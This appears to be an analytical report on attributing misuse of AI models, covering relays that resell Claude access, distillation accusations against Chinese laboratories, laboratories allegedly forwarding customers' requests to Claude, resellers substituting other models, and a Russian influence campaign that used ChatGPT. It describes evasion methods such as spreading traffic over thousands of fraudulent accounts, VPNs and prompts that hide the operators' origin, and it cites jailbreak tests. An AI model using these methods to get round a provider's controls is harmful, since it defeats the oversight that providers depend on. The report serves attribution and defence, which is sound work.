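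Suppose a relay has 1,000 accounts and 500 customers, and sends each request through an account picked at random. One customer is a laboratory that makes 100,000 requests a day. The other 499 make 40 each. Every account then carries about 100 of the laboratory's requests a day and 20 from the other customers. The provider sees 1,000 moderately busy accounts, each handling a mixture of tasks. None of them belongs to the laboratory, and if the provider bans one, the laboratory loses a thousandth of its capacity.

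Anthropic found an account of this kind while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had written the application in about an hour. An investigator who attributed all the account's messages to that customer would have been wrong about most of them.

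A relay can usually tell its customers apart, because it has to bill them. Most relays run one of two free programs, and the newer one, sub2api, includes user accounts, per-user billing and a feature for auditing prompts. The relay may therefore have records that connect a request to a customer. To get them, the provider would need the relay's cooperation or a court order like the one Microsoft obtained against Storm-2139.

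### Counting relays from the outside

The security firm Team Cymru searched the internet for relays in 2026 and confirmed 10,867 in eight days, as Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The total later passed 80,000. Some or all of the increase may come from the longer search, which would find more existing relays and might count a relay twice if it changed address. All but 58 of the first 10,867 ran sub2api or its predecessor, perhaps partly because scans most easily find software that the searchers already know how to recognise.

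The relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no provider hosted more than about 11 percent of them. In one cluster of 304 relays on American servers, Team Cymru recorded connections from over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. This only roughly indicates how many customers share a relay, because an address can represent one person or a whole office.

Seventeen relays sent data straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that so much uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. But Team Cymru could not see the prompts or the answers, so it could not confirm that anyone was distilling Claude.

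The ratio alone does little to settle the question. Coding assistants often resend the whole conversation with each step, so an ordinary programmer may also upload far more than they download. A laboratory collecting long answers as training data would tend to have a lower ratio, while one using Claude to grade another model's answers would have a high ratio because it would send long texts and get back short scores.

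In *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, Cimpanu (2026) writes that some servers in a sample of 100 "looked like they were carrying out distillation attacks". Traffic volumes are not enough to support that claim. Cimpanu adds that companies use similar gateways to store repeated answers and reduce their bills, while criminals use them to hide activity from hacked accounts. Relay software on a server is therefore weak evidence of what its customers intend.

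Most relay users are probably ordinary developers rather than laboratories, and an investigator who finds a relay should expect this even if a few laboratories send a large share of the requests. According to Commsrisk, Qian argues that beyond the handful of companies Anthropic accuses, it has underestimated a much larger market of people with many different motives.

### The evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

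Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges per account.

One relay network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic does not say whether the 24,000 accounts it counted include this network's. If they do, most of them belonged to a service that other people were also using.

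Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence and described some of its evidence. The grades in the right-hand column are inferred from how relays work.

| Laboratory | Evidence described | How easily another party could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing | Very easily: a relay may do this for all its customers |
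| DeepSeek | Requests for censorship-safe answers to political questions | Easily: other developers of Chinese chatbots need them too |
| DeepSeek | Request metadata that led to particular researchers | Easily if the sender writes the metadata; with difficulty if the provider records it |
| Moonshot | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles | The same, and anyone can read the profiles |
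| MiniMax | Request metadata and infrastructure | Depends on whether the servers were MiniMax's own or a relay's |
| MiniMax | Timing that fitted its public product roadmap | Easily, and a match could also arise by chance |
| MiniMax | A switch of nearly half the traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Very easily: many customers want the newest model |
| Some of the three | Other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms | With difficulty, though the companies could share a mistake |

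Shared payments and coordinated timing are good evidence that one party controls a set of accounts, but that party may be a relay. Anthropic took the coordination among DeepSeek's accounts as a sign of load balancing, or dividing work evenly among accounts, and a relay has the same reason to balance the traffic of all its customers. These clues therefore cannot distinguish a laboratory that runs its own accounts from one that shares a relay with strangers.

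Timing is also a weak clue. If a laboratory releases a model every three months, a campaign that ends at a random moment has a one-in-three chance of ending in the month before a release, so a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 3. The match with MiniMax would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had predicted the release from the traffic alone. Anthropic detected the campaign before the model came out, but MiniMax's roadmap was already public.

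The case therefore rests largely on the metadata, which Anthropic does not describe. The sender's software writes some fields of a request, such as a user label, and the provider records others, such as the network address. When a request comes through a relay, the fields the provider records describe the relay rather than the user. Unless the researchers sometimes connected directly, the details that identified them probably came from their own software, and an impostor could have sent the same ones.

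But a laboratory that hoped to use Claude unnoticed for months would gain little from planting a rival's name in its requests. Suppose ten laboratories, including Moonshot, could plausibly have run the Moonshot campaign, so the prior odds that Moonshot ran it are 1 to 9. If each of the others would have framed Moonshot 1 percent of the time, matching metadata would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 100, which could still raise the probability that Moonshot was responsible to about 92 percent.

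The share of the traffic that carried the metadata may matter more than whether the metadata was genuine. If it appeared in only 5 percent of the 3.4 million exchanges, for example, Anthropic would have had to link the other 95 percent to Moonshot in some other way. If those exchanges came through a relay, some of them could have been requests from the relay's other customers.

### The growing count for Alibaba

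Anthropic accused Alibaba of stealing its AI capabilities in a letter to US senators in June. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the letter attributed around 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to the company, who used about 25,000 fake accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which one person could easily produce.

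In September, Anthropic published much larger figures for Alibaba and added other laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
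| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have measured DeepSeek during an unusually busy fortnight. Some of the Moonshot and DeepSeek traffic also consisted of customers' requests that the companies allegedly forwarded to Claude (see the next section).

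The two figures for Alibaba are also difficult to reconcile. If both counts are right, no more than 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June. At least 122 million must have followed in the eight weeks to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with the roughly 640,000 a day implied by the June letter. Either the daily rate more than tripled, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba earlier traffic that it had not counted in June. Growth is plausible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. But a provider's count can also rise because it has changed how it groups requests.

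Anthropic's September account gives more detail on what Alibaba did with Claude than on how investigators identified Alibaba. The content of the requests may have helped. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop internal infrastructure and the practice environments in which its models learn. An outsider would struggle to produce a company's private code, so requests containing it would be strong evidence of who sent them, but much weaker evidence of who sent other requests on the same account.

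### A false merge in a shared pool

Anthropic says Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic has not published how the traffic was divided, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a pool handles a million requests a day, and an investigator who finds Alibaba's private code in many of them attributes every account in the pool to Alibaba.

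| Customer | Requests actually sent | Requests attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| DeepSeek | 200,000 | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 50,000 | 0 |
| Unrelated customers | 50,000 | 0 |

The investigator has overstated Alibaba's use by 43 percent and missed the other two companies. A student who bought a few dollars' worth of access now appears to be part of Alibaba's campaign.

The mistake can spread from one relay to others. Suppose the investigator has already identified 400 accounts at another relay as DeepSeek's, and then finds DeepSeek's requests in this pool. If the investigator treats a shared account as proof of a shared operator, they would attribute the 400 accounts to Alibaba too. They could add Xiaomi's accounts at other relays in the same way. They would then be treating three companies, and all the strangers who used the same relays, as a single operator.

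A better way of grouping accounts would not fix this, because an account that carries requests from both Alibaba and DeepSeek belongs in two groups at once. The example of accounts A to E in the first section had a correct grouping only because it assumed that each account had one operator. The investigator has to group requests, or at least conversations, instead of accounts.

A small random sample would often reveal the problem. If the investigator read ten requests chosen at random from the hypothetical pool, the chance that all ten came from Alibaba would be about 3 percent. Ten requests from one account might be less informative, because some relays may keep a customer on the same account for a while.

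Software often leaves text in its requests that helps a provider group them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each of its distillation requests. A provider could count the requests containing that prompt and ignore the account's other requests. Grouping works less well when several operators use the same method. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning with the same technique, so a provider that grouped requests by technique alone would put both companies' requests in one group.

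Customers' movements after a ban can also suggest whether two pools belong to the same relay. If one relay runs both pools and loses the first, all its customers are likely to turn up in the second at about the same time. If requests with one distinctive prompt move while the other customers stay or scatter, a single customer has probably changed its supplier. This is an inference, and Anthropic has not said whether it used such a test.

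Anthropic evidently examined activity within accounts to find the requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It hasn't explained whether it removed them from Alibaba's 151 million. Anthropic says it attributes relay activity to an organisation and then acts against the whole organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This makes enforcement more effective when the accounts are grouped correctly, but grouping them wrongly would affect many more people.

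### When the laboratory did not send the requests

A company can also train on Claude's outputs without sending any requests itself. Some relays save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training data. The people who wrote the prompts had used applications or routing services that kept copies.

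In such a case, the usual chain from account to operator to sponsor leads to the wrong party. The operator may be a programmer fixing a website, who has no sponsor and doesn't know that anyone is keeping the conversation. SenseTime benefits but doesn't appear in Anthropic's records of those requests, so Anthropic would need other evidence. Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed its training data, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

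Because developers can buy conversations, investigators can also learn less from the finished model. If a Chinese model answers in Claude's style, its developer may have sent Claude millions of requests, bought the answers from someone else, or collected text that users had posted online. The resemblance may support a claim about where the training data came from, but it is poor evidence of who held the accounts.

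MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own relay. According to Anthropic, a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and not to Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax created the relay to collect conversations for training.

The list of models is weak evidence of that purpose. A relay's customers pay mainly for models they cannot easily get, and they can buy Chinese models directly, so an independent reseller might well offer the same models. Leaving out MiniMax's models would be more surprising for a MiniMax subsidiary, but a company hiding its ownership has an obvious reason to do so. The accusation depends on the link between the two companies, and Anthropic does not explain how it found that link.

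If the link is real, ordinary customers write all the prompts sent through this relay, and MiniMax collects the answers. A provider that attributed the traffic to MiniMax would correctly identify who controlled the accounts but not who wrote the prompts. If it decided that the relay was independent, it would miss that MiniMax was keeping the answers.

### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its new figures, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that these companies extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

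Awareness is a weaker claim than sponsorship, because a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it. The agencies do not give evidence of awareness in their summary or their account of attribution.

Five of the six companies the agencies name are also among the seven laboratories that Anthropic accused. The sixth is StepFun, and the other two on Anthropic's list are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap gives some support to both lists, but the lists may share sources, since Anthropic says it passes intelligence to the authorities. The agencies probably had other information too, because they also cover models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, whose traffic Anthropic cannot see.

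Some details in the advisory conflict with public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The agencies also date R1 to early 2025, before any of these three models was released. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updates and given the wrong period. The error suggests that nobody checked the list carefully, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent.

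The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without an account or a relay, so the model's presence on the list is not evidence that Moonshot evaded anyone's controls.

A more serious discrepancy is over whether Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing so, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the accusation and say Moonshot used the data to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Its account of Moonshot mostly concerns Claude Opus.

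Both statements can be true. Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a relay, or used a cloud company whose traffic Anthropic sees less well. The agencies may also know something that Anthropic chose not to publish. Still, Anthropic is the company best placed to confirm the charge, and it did not do so in its published findings.

### Replies and criticism

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry's Mao Ning urged the US to refrain from unfounded accusations, and said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations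 against China*, 2026).

The ministry defended distillation, but whether the practice is acceptable is a separate question from whether DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts to carry it out. Neither ministry suggested another culprit or claimed that somebody had framed the companies.

The companies said even less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, as 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Silence is weak evidence either way, because an innocent company would struggle to prove that it had never sent a request, and a guilty one would have good reason not to discuss its training data.

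Both Anthropic and some of its critics have interests in the dispute. In June, Tian Feng told the state-owned Global Times that Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, identify Tian as a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months after his comments. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its February post used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

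Independent researchers objected to the charge about Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some stressed the model's technical innovations. The lack of published evidence is the stronger objection, because a laboratory can both innovate and distill.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation mattered either, because an exchange may be anything from a one-word grade to a long solution to a programming problem. Lawfare compared Anthropic's 16 million exchanges with an attack on Google's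 Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, but Anthropic and Google may not have counted the same thing.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that the relay market exists by scanning for relay software, as Team Cymru did, and by buying access to see which models a relay offers. They can also trace some of the payments. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines the cryptocurrency that helps to pay for this market. Many cryptocurrencies record payments on public ledgers, so an investigator may be able to connect several relays to one owner. A payment to a relay shows that someone bought access, but not what they asked the model.

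A researcher could also test whether a relay's conversations end up in a laboratory's training data by sending invented facts through the relay, publishing them nowhere else, and later asking new models about them. If a model reproduced the facts, its developer had probably obtained the conversations. This would support an accusation like the one against SenseTime, though a negative result would prove little, because models do not retain everything they train on. The test could not show whether the developer owned the relay or had bought the data from a vendor.

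The link between particular requests and a particular laboratory is much harder to check. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post describes the types of evidence but includes no account records, metadata or network addresses. It also doesn't name the shell company that Anthropic connects to MiniMax, so nobody else can look up who owns the company.

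Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The requests may contain other customers' private information, and the laboratories could learn what to remove from a detailed account of the metadata. Anthropic could let an outside auditor examine a random sample from each campaign without publishing it. The auditor could report how many requests were directly linked to the laboratory, how many Anthropic had included only because they shared an account or a relay, and how many appeared to come from someone else.

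## Customer requests forwarded to Claude: what Anthropic reported about Moonshot and DeepSeek

In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as coming from their own models. If the accusation is right, some of the people whose requests reached Anthropic had never tried to use Claude, unlike those who bought access through MiniMax's alleged relay, who knew they were using it.

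### The allegation and the replies

Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through a relay with 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, too few to attract attention. Moonshot allegedly showed Claude's answers to the customers and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

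According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified certain coding harnesses, programs that programmers often use to give a model access to their files and tools. DeepSeek then allegedly tagged the users of those harnesses and forwarded selected users' requests to Claude Opus. One of the harnesses was Anthropic's Claude Code, so a forwarded session may have looked much like one from an ordinary Claude customer.

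Anthropic does not explain how it knows what Moonshot's customers saw, but the conversations could have shown it. If a user's next message responds to a detail that appears only in Claude's answer, the user must have seen that answer. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi instead saved customers' conversations with Xiaomi's own models and later replayed them through Claude. In those replays, the user's next message would respond to the Xiaomi model's answer. Anthropic has not said that it compared messages this way, so this explanation is an inference.

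Neither company commented to Bloomberg. The commerce ministry rejected the American distillation charges before Anthropic published, so it was not replying to the forwarding allegation, although 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports the two together. 钛媒体's *Anthropic之恶*, a hostile commentary on a Chinese technology site, objects that all the figures come from Anthropic's own monitoring and that no third party has checked them.

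The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies. An investigation does not confirm the allegation, but the regulator may be able to check it by demanding the companies' records of where they sent each request. Anthropic can see only the requests that reach it.

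### A surveillance request meant for Kimi

Anthropic judged that one user whose requests were forwarded was likely affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The user uploaded data about one person from an archive of surveillance footage and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities, institutes linked to a state electronics group, and a major state-owned company. The user believed the model was Kimi. Anthropic does not report what Claude answered.

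The choice of cameras fits a military user, but police or counterintelligence officers protecting the same sites might have the same footage. Anthropic may have had other evidence. The user did not know an American company was involved, so they had no reason to plant clues for it. Forwarding can therefore make the content of a request more reliable evidence of who wrote it, even though the account details reveal nothing about that user.

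The user in this case had asked for a Chinese model and done nothing to evade Anthropic's restrictions. A provider that overlooked the forwarding would probably conclude instead that someone in the Chinese military had used a relay to get Claude. It would see military-related work from China, where it does not sell access, arriving through fraudulent accounts that appeared to be in Singapore.

DeepSeek's alleged forwarding could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic describes an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. If both sets of requests came through one pool of accounts, an investigator might suspect that Russian and Chinese agencies were working together, when all the operator and the engineers had in common was that they had chosen DeepSeek.

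The table describes the parties to the surveillance request. Anthropic's account supports the entries for the user and Moonshot, but much of the rest is inferred from how relays work.

| Party | What it knew | What it chose | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The footage and its purpose, but not that Claude was involved | To analyse one person's behaviour | The surveillance request |
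| Laboratory (Moonshot) | Its own customer's account, and where the request went | To forward the request and conceal this | The forwarding, and possibly any answer at all |
| Relay | That Moonshot, or someone acting for it, was buying access; perhaps the content | To supply fraudulent accounts | This route to Claude |
| Account holder | Perhaps nothing, if the identity was false or stolen | Perhaps nothing | Little or nothing |
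| Provider (Anthropic) | The content and the relay's account details, but at first probably not who was behind them | To serve the account, and later to investigate | Claude's answer, if it had recognised the content or the relay in time |

The table omits the person in the footage because they took no part in the exchange, although they had the most to lose from it.

### Several correct answers to one question

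If Claude did analyse the footage, then the user requested the analysis, Moonshot caused Claude rather than Kimi to write it, and Claude generated it. An operator is usually defined as whoever directs the requests, but that definition does not settle who the operator was here, because the user directed the work and Moonshot directed the request to Claude. The useful answer depends on why someone wants to identify the operator.

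To stop access, Anthropic should look for Moonshot and the relay, because the user has no Anthropic account to ban. Closing the relay's accounts would stop Claude from being used until Moonshot found other accounts. The surveillance could still continue, because Moonshot could answer the requests with Kimi instead, and only Moonshot could close the user's Kimi account.

The user is responsible for trying to monitor someone, Moonshot for deceiving a customer and exposing the customer's data, and the relay for supplying fraudulent accounts. Moonshot might also share responsibility for the surveillance if it knew what the user was doing, but the forwarding alone does not show that it knew, because a system can select and forward a request without any employee reading it. It would be wrong to blame the user for evading Anthropic's controls, however objectionable the surveillance was.

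An investigator who wants to warn a victim first has to choose between the person in the footage and the user who sent the request. The person in the footage might want to know about the surveillance, but the request may not name them, and a provider could hardly contact them safely. The user is also a victim if Moonshot sent their data to a foreign company without telling them. Moonshot knows how to reach the user, but Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

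This last purpose can be urgent, as another of Anthropic's examples shows. An engineer using Kimi to build a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies. Those credentials needed to be changed, whoever was to blame. Anthropic might have been able to identify the companies from the code without learning the engineer's name.

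An investigator could avoid some confusion by recording separately who wrote a request, who sent it to the model and who held the account. If the record has only one field for "the culprit", a mistake about one of these carries over to the other two.

### A different model sold as Claude

Customers can also be told they are using Claude when they are using another model. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50021 for a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, one of whom used the alias "kl1zy". The group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

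A customer of this service could be wrongly connected with misuse in two ways. If investigators found a phishing email that the customer had obtained from the service, the customer might honestly say that Claude had written it, but Anthropic would have no record of the request, having never received it. A stranger could also use the customer's stolen credentials to send harmful requests that did reach Claude, and Anthropic's logs would link those requests to the customer.

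If an investigator found no matching output in Anthropic's records, that would not show that the customer was lying, because an honest customer of GTG-50021 should expect the same result.

### Do unofficial sellers deliver the advertised model?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested this for three unofficial sellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They had found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and chose three that were popular, accessible and offered the models they wanted to test. They bought access to eight models from each seller, making 24 combinations of seller and model.

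They identified the models with a tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with reference answers from known models. The known model with the closest answers counts as the match. Eleven of the 24 services, or 46 percent, matched a model other than the one advertised. Sorting the published matches by developer gives a more detailed picture:

| Closest match | Services |
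|---|---|
| The advertised model | 10 |
| The advertised model, but with unusually different answers | 3 |
| Another model from the same developer | 7 |
| A model from a different developer | 4 |

Seven of the matches were to another model from the same developer, so they would rarely mislead anyone about which company's model wrote a text. Some do not look like attempts to save money. For example, one seller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5. The other four matter more for attribution because the matched model came from a different developer. Two sellers' versions of GPT-5 most closely resembled a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

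Like any classifier with a fixed list of suspects, LLMmap can choose only from the models on its list, so it will misidentify a model that isn't there. In three of the four matches to another developer, the seller's answers differed more from the supposed match than any official service's answers differed from its own reference. These matches are good evidence that the seller was not delivering the advertised model in its normal form, but weak evidence of what it delivered instead.

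LLMmap's ordinary errors cannot explain the results. Zhang and colleagues set up six services whose true models they knew, and LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time and missed substitutions 5 percent of the time. With a 3 percent false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, not 11. Real sellers may be harder to judge because they can change settings or use models that the test did not include.

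All three sellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test as matching the real model, but correctly answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. A seller might have altered the settings or sent only some requests to another model.

None of the tested models was Claude, and three popular sellers are not a random sample. The results show that substitution was not unique to GTG-50021, but not how often people who buy Claude from a reseller get a different model.

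### Catching a seller that substitutes only sometimes

A seller that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch, because no single answer reveals the swap. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures, across a batch of answers, how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it. The test allows for legitimate differences in settings between services. When another model wrote 10 percent of the answers, the test detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent.

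Researchers could use a similar test to look for forwarding by Moonshot. In July 2026, the company released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, so researchers could run the model themselves and compare its answers with those from Moonshot's paid service. A difference alone would not prove that Claude had written the paid service's answers, but comparing those answers with Claude's might.

A negative result would be less informative. Moonshot may have stopped forwarding requests after Anthropic published, or may forward too small a share for a batch test to detect. Anthropic has not said what share of Moonshot's traffic the 300,000 requests represented. To test DeepSeek, researchers would need to send requests through one of the harnesses it allegedly looked for, since questions typed into an ordinary chat page might never be forwarded. 林 points out that outsiders can test a model whose weights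 are public, but they need the service's own records to confirm which model answered an online request.

### When someone reports that a model wrote a harmful text

Users, journalists and researchers often attribute harmful answers to the model named by the service they used. Even if services rarely substitute another model, many of these reports can be wrong if the substitute refuses harmful requests less often. As an invented example, suppose people send 10,000 harmful requests to services sold as Claude, and 2 percent of them go to another model. Claude answers 1 percent of the harmful requests it receives, and the other model answers 20 percent.

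| Model that received the request | Requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9,800 | 98 |
| The substitute | 200 | 40 |
| Total labelled "Claude" | 10,000 | 138 |

The substitute received only one request in 50 but wrote 29 percent of the harmful answers that people would attribute to Claude.

Researchers who test a model only through unofficial services can also judge it safer than it is, or slightly more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and scored the answers for harmfulness. With one jailbreak, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the three sellers' versions scored about 0.67. With another, one seller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official service's scored 0.02, though both scores are very low.

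Silent forwarding similarly affects reports about Kimi. If Claude wrote a harmful answer that Moonshot displayed, the user would naturally complain to Moonshot, but Anthropic would hold the record of Claude's role. A safety test of Kimi might also have measured Claude's safeguards on some questions and Kimi's on others.

A screenshot is therefore evidence of the name a service displayed, but much weaker evidence of which model answered. Asking the model to identify itself adds little, because a seller can instruct it to give any name. A report is easier to check if the person used the provider's official service and kept the time and identifier of the request, which the provider can compare with its logs. An unofficial service may close before anyone can repeat the request. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote up their results.

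## The International Burke Institute: Russian operators and a self-described Israeli institute

Russian operators used ChatGPT to publicise the International Burke Institute (IBI), a think tank that called itself Israeli. They chose an American model themselves, unlike the people whose requests Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude, who did not know that an American company could read them. The operators told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, and OpenAI could see that instruction even though readers of the finished posts could not.

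### The campaign and the think tank

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". The operators connected through virtual private networks (VPNs) because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They wrote their prompts in Russian, requesting social media comments, mostly in English, and asked ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their origin. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn.

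Most of this work promoted articles on IBI's website. Some posts came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that posed as ordinary users. One operator also wrote German posts for Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

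The institute's main product was an index that claimed to measure the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries. Šlerka (2026) reports in *International Burke Institute* that the index ranked the United States first, China second, Switzerland third, Russia fourth, France 19th and Germany 21st. OpenAI says the index cast Russia in a favourable light, but because it also put the United States first, its rankings are weak evidence of who compiled it.

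OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had published under experts' names between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One of the copied articles, about migration, was by Kate Hooper and two colleagues at the Migration Policy Institute. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the 36 articles. If it chose them at random, very probably more than 80 percent of the site's articles under experts' names from that period were copied.

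The campaign's posts typically got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Operations in Category Three are active on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences. Šlerka found that the index and some of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts.

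### What each observer could see

The table compares the evidence available to different observers. The entries for Meta and the Israeli bank are partly inferred from the records such organisations normally keep.

| Observer | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of the posts | Fluent English, the institute's name, its Israeli address | Who wrote the posts, or the instructions behind them |
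| Anyone who checked the website | Copied articles, false credits, traces of a Slavic language | Who ran the site |
| OpenAI | Russian prompts, the request to hide Russian origins, VPN connections | Who controlled the institute or paid the operators |
| Meta | Related Facebook and Instagram accounts and their logins | The prompts, unless OpenAI shared them |
| The institute's bank in Israel | The holder of the account that took donations | The ChatGPT accounts |

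Some clues were public because the operators had not used ChatGPT for everything. OpenAI says its models did not write the website's articles, one of which called a former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker was unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet also used odd English, promising "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

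These mistakes are evidence of the language someone drafted the text in, but not of the country they were in. The copied articles are even weaker evidence of their publisher's language, because native speakers wrote them.

### How hiding from readers informed the provider

The operators used VPNs to hide their location from OpenAI and fluent English to hide their origin from readers. But to get that English from ChatGPT, they had to tell the model what to conceal, which gave OpenAI evidence it would not have had if they had been fluent themselves. In the authorship experiments, by contrast, volunteers disguised their own prose, so the classifiers could use only the finished text.

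Wanting better English is not suspicious, and it is much more common than wanting to hide one's nationality. To see how much this difference matters, suppose a provider reviews accounts that prompt in Russian for political comments in English, and a tenth of them belong to covert campaigns.

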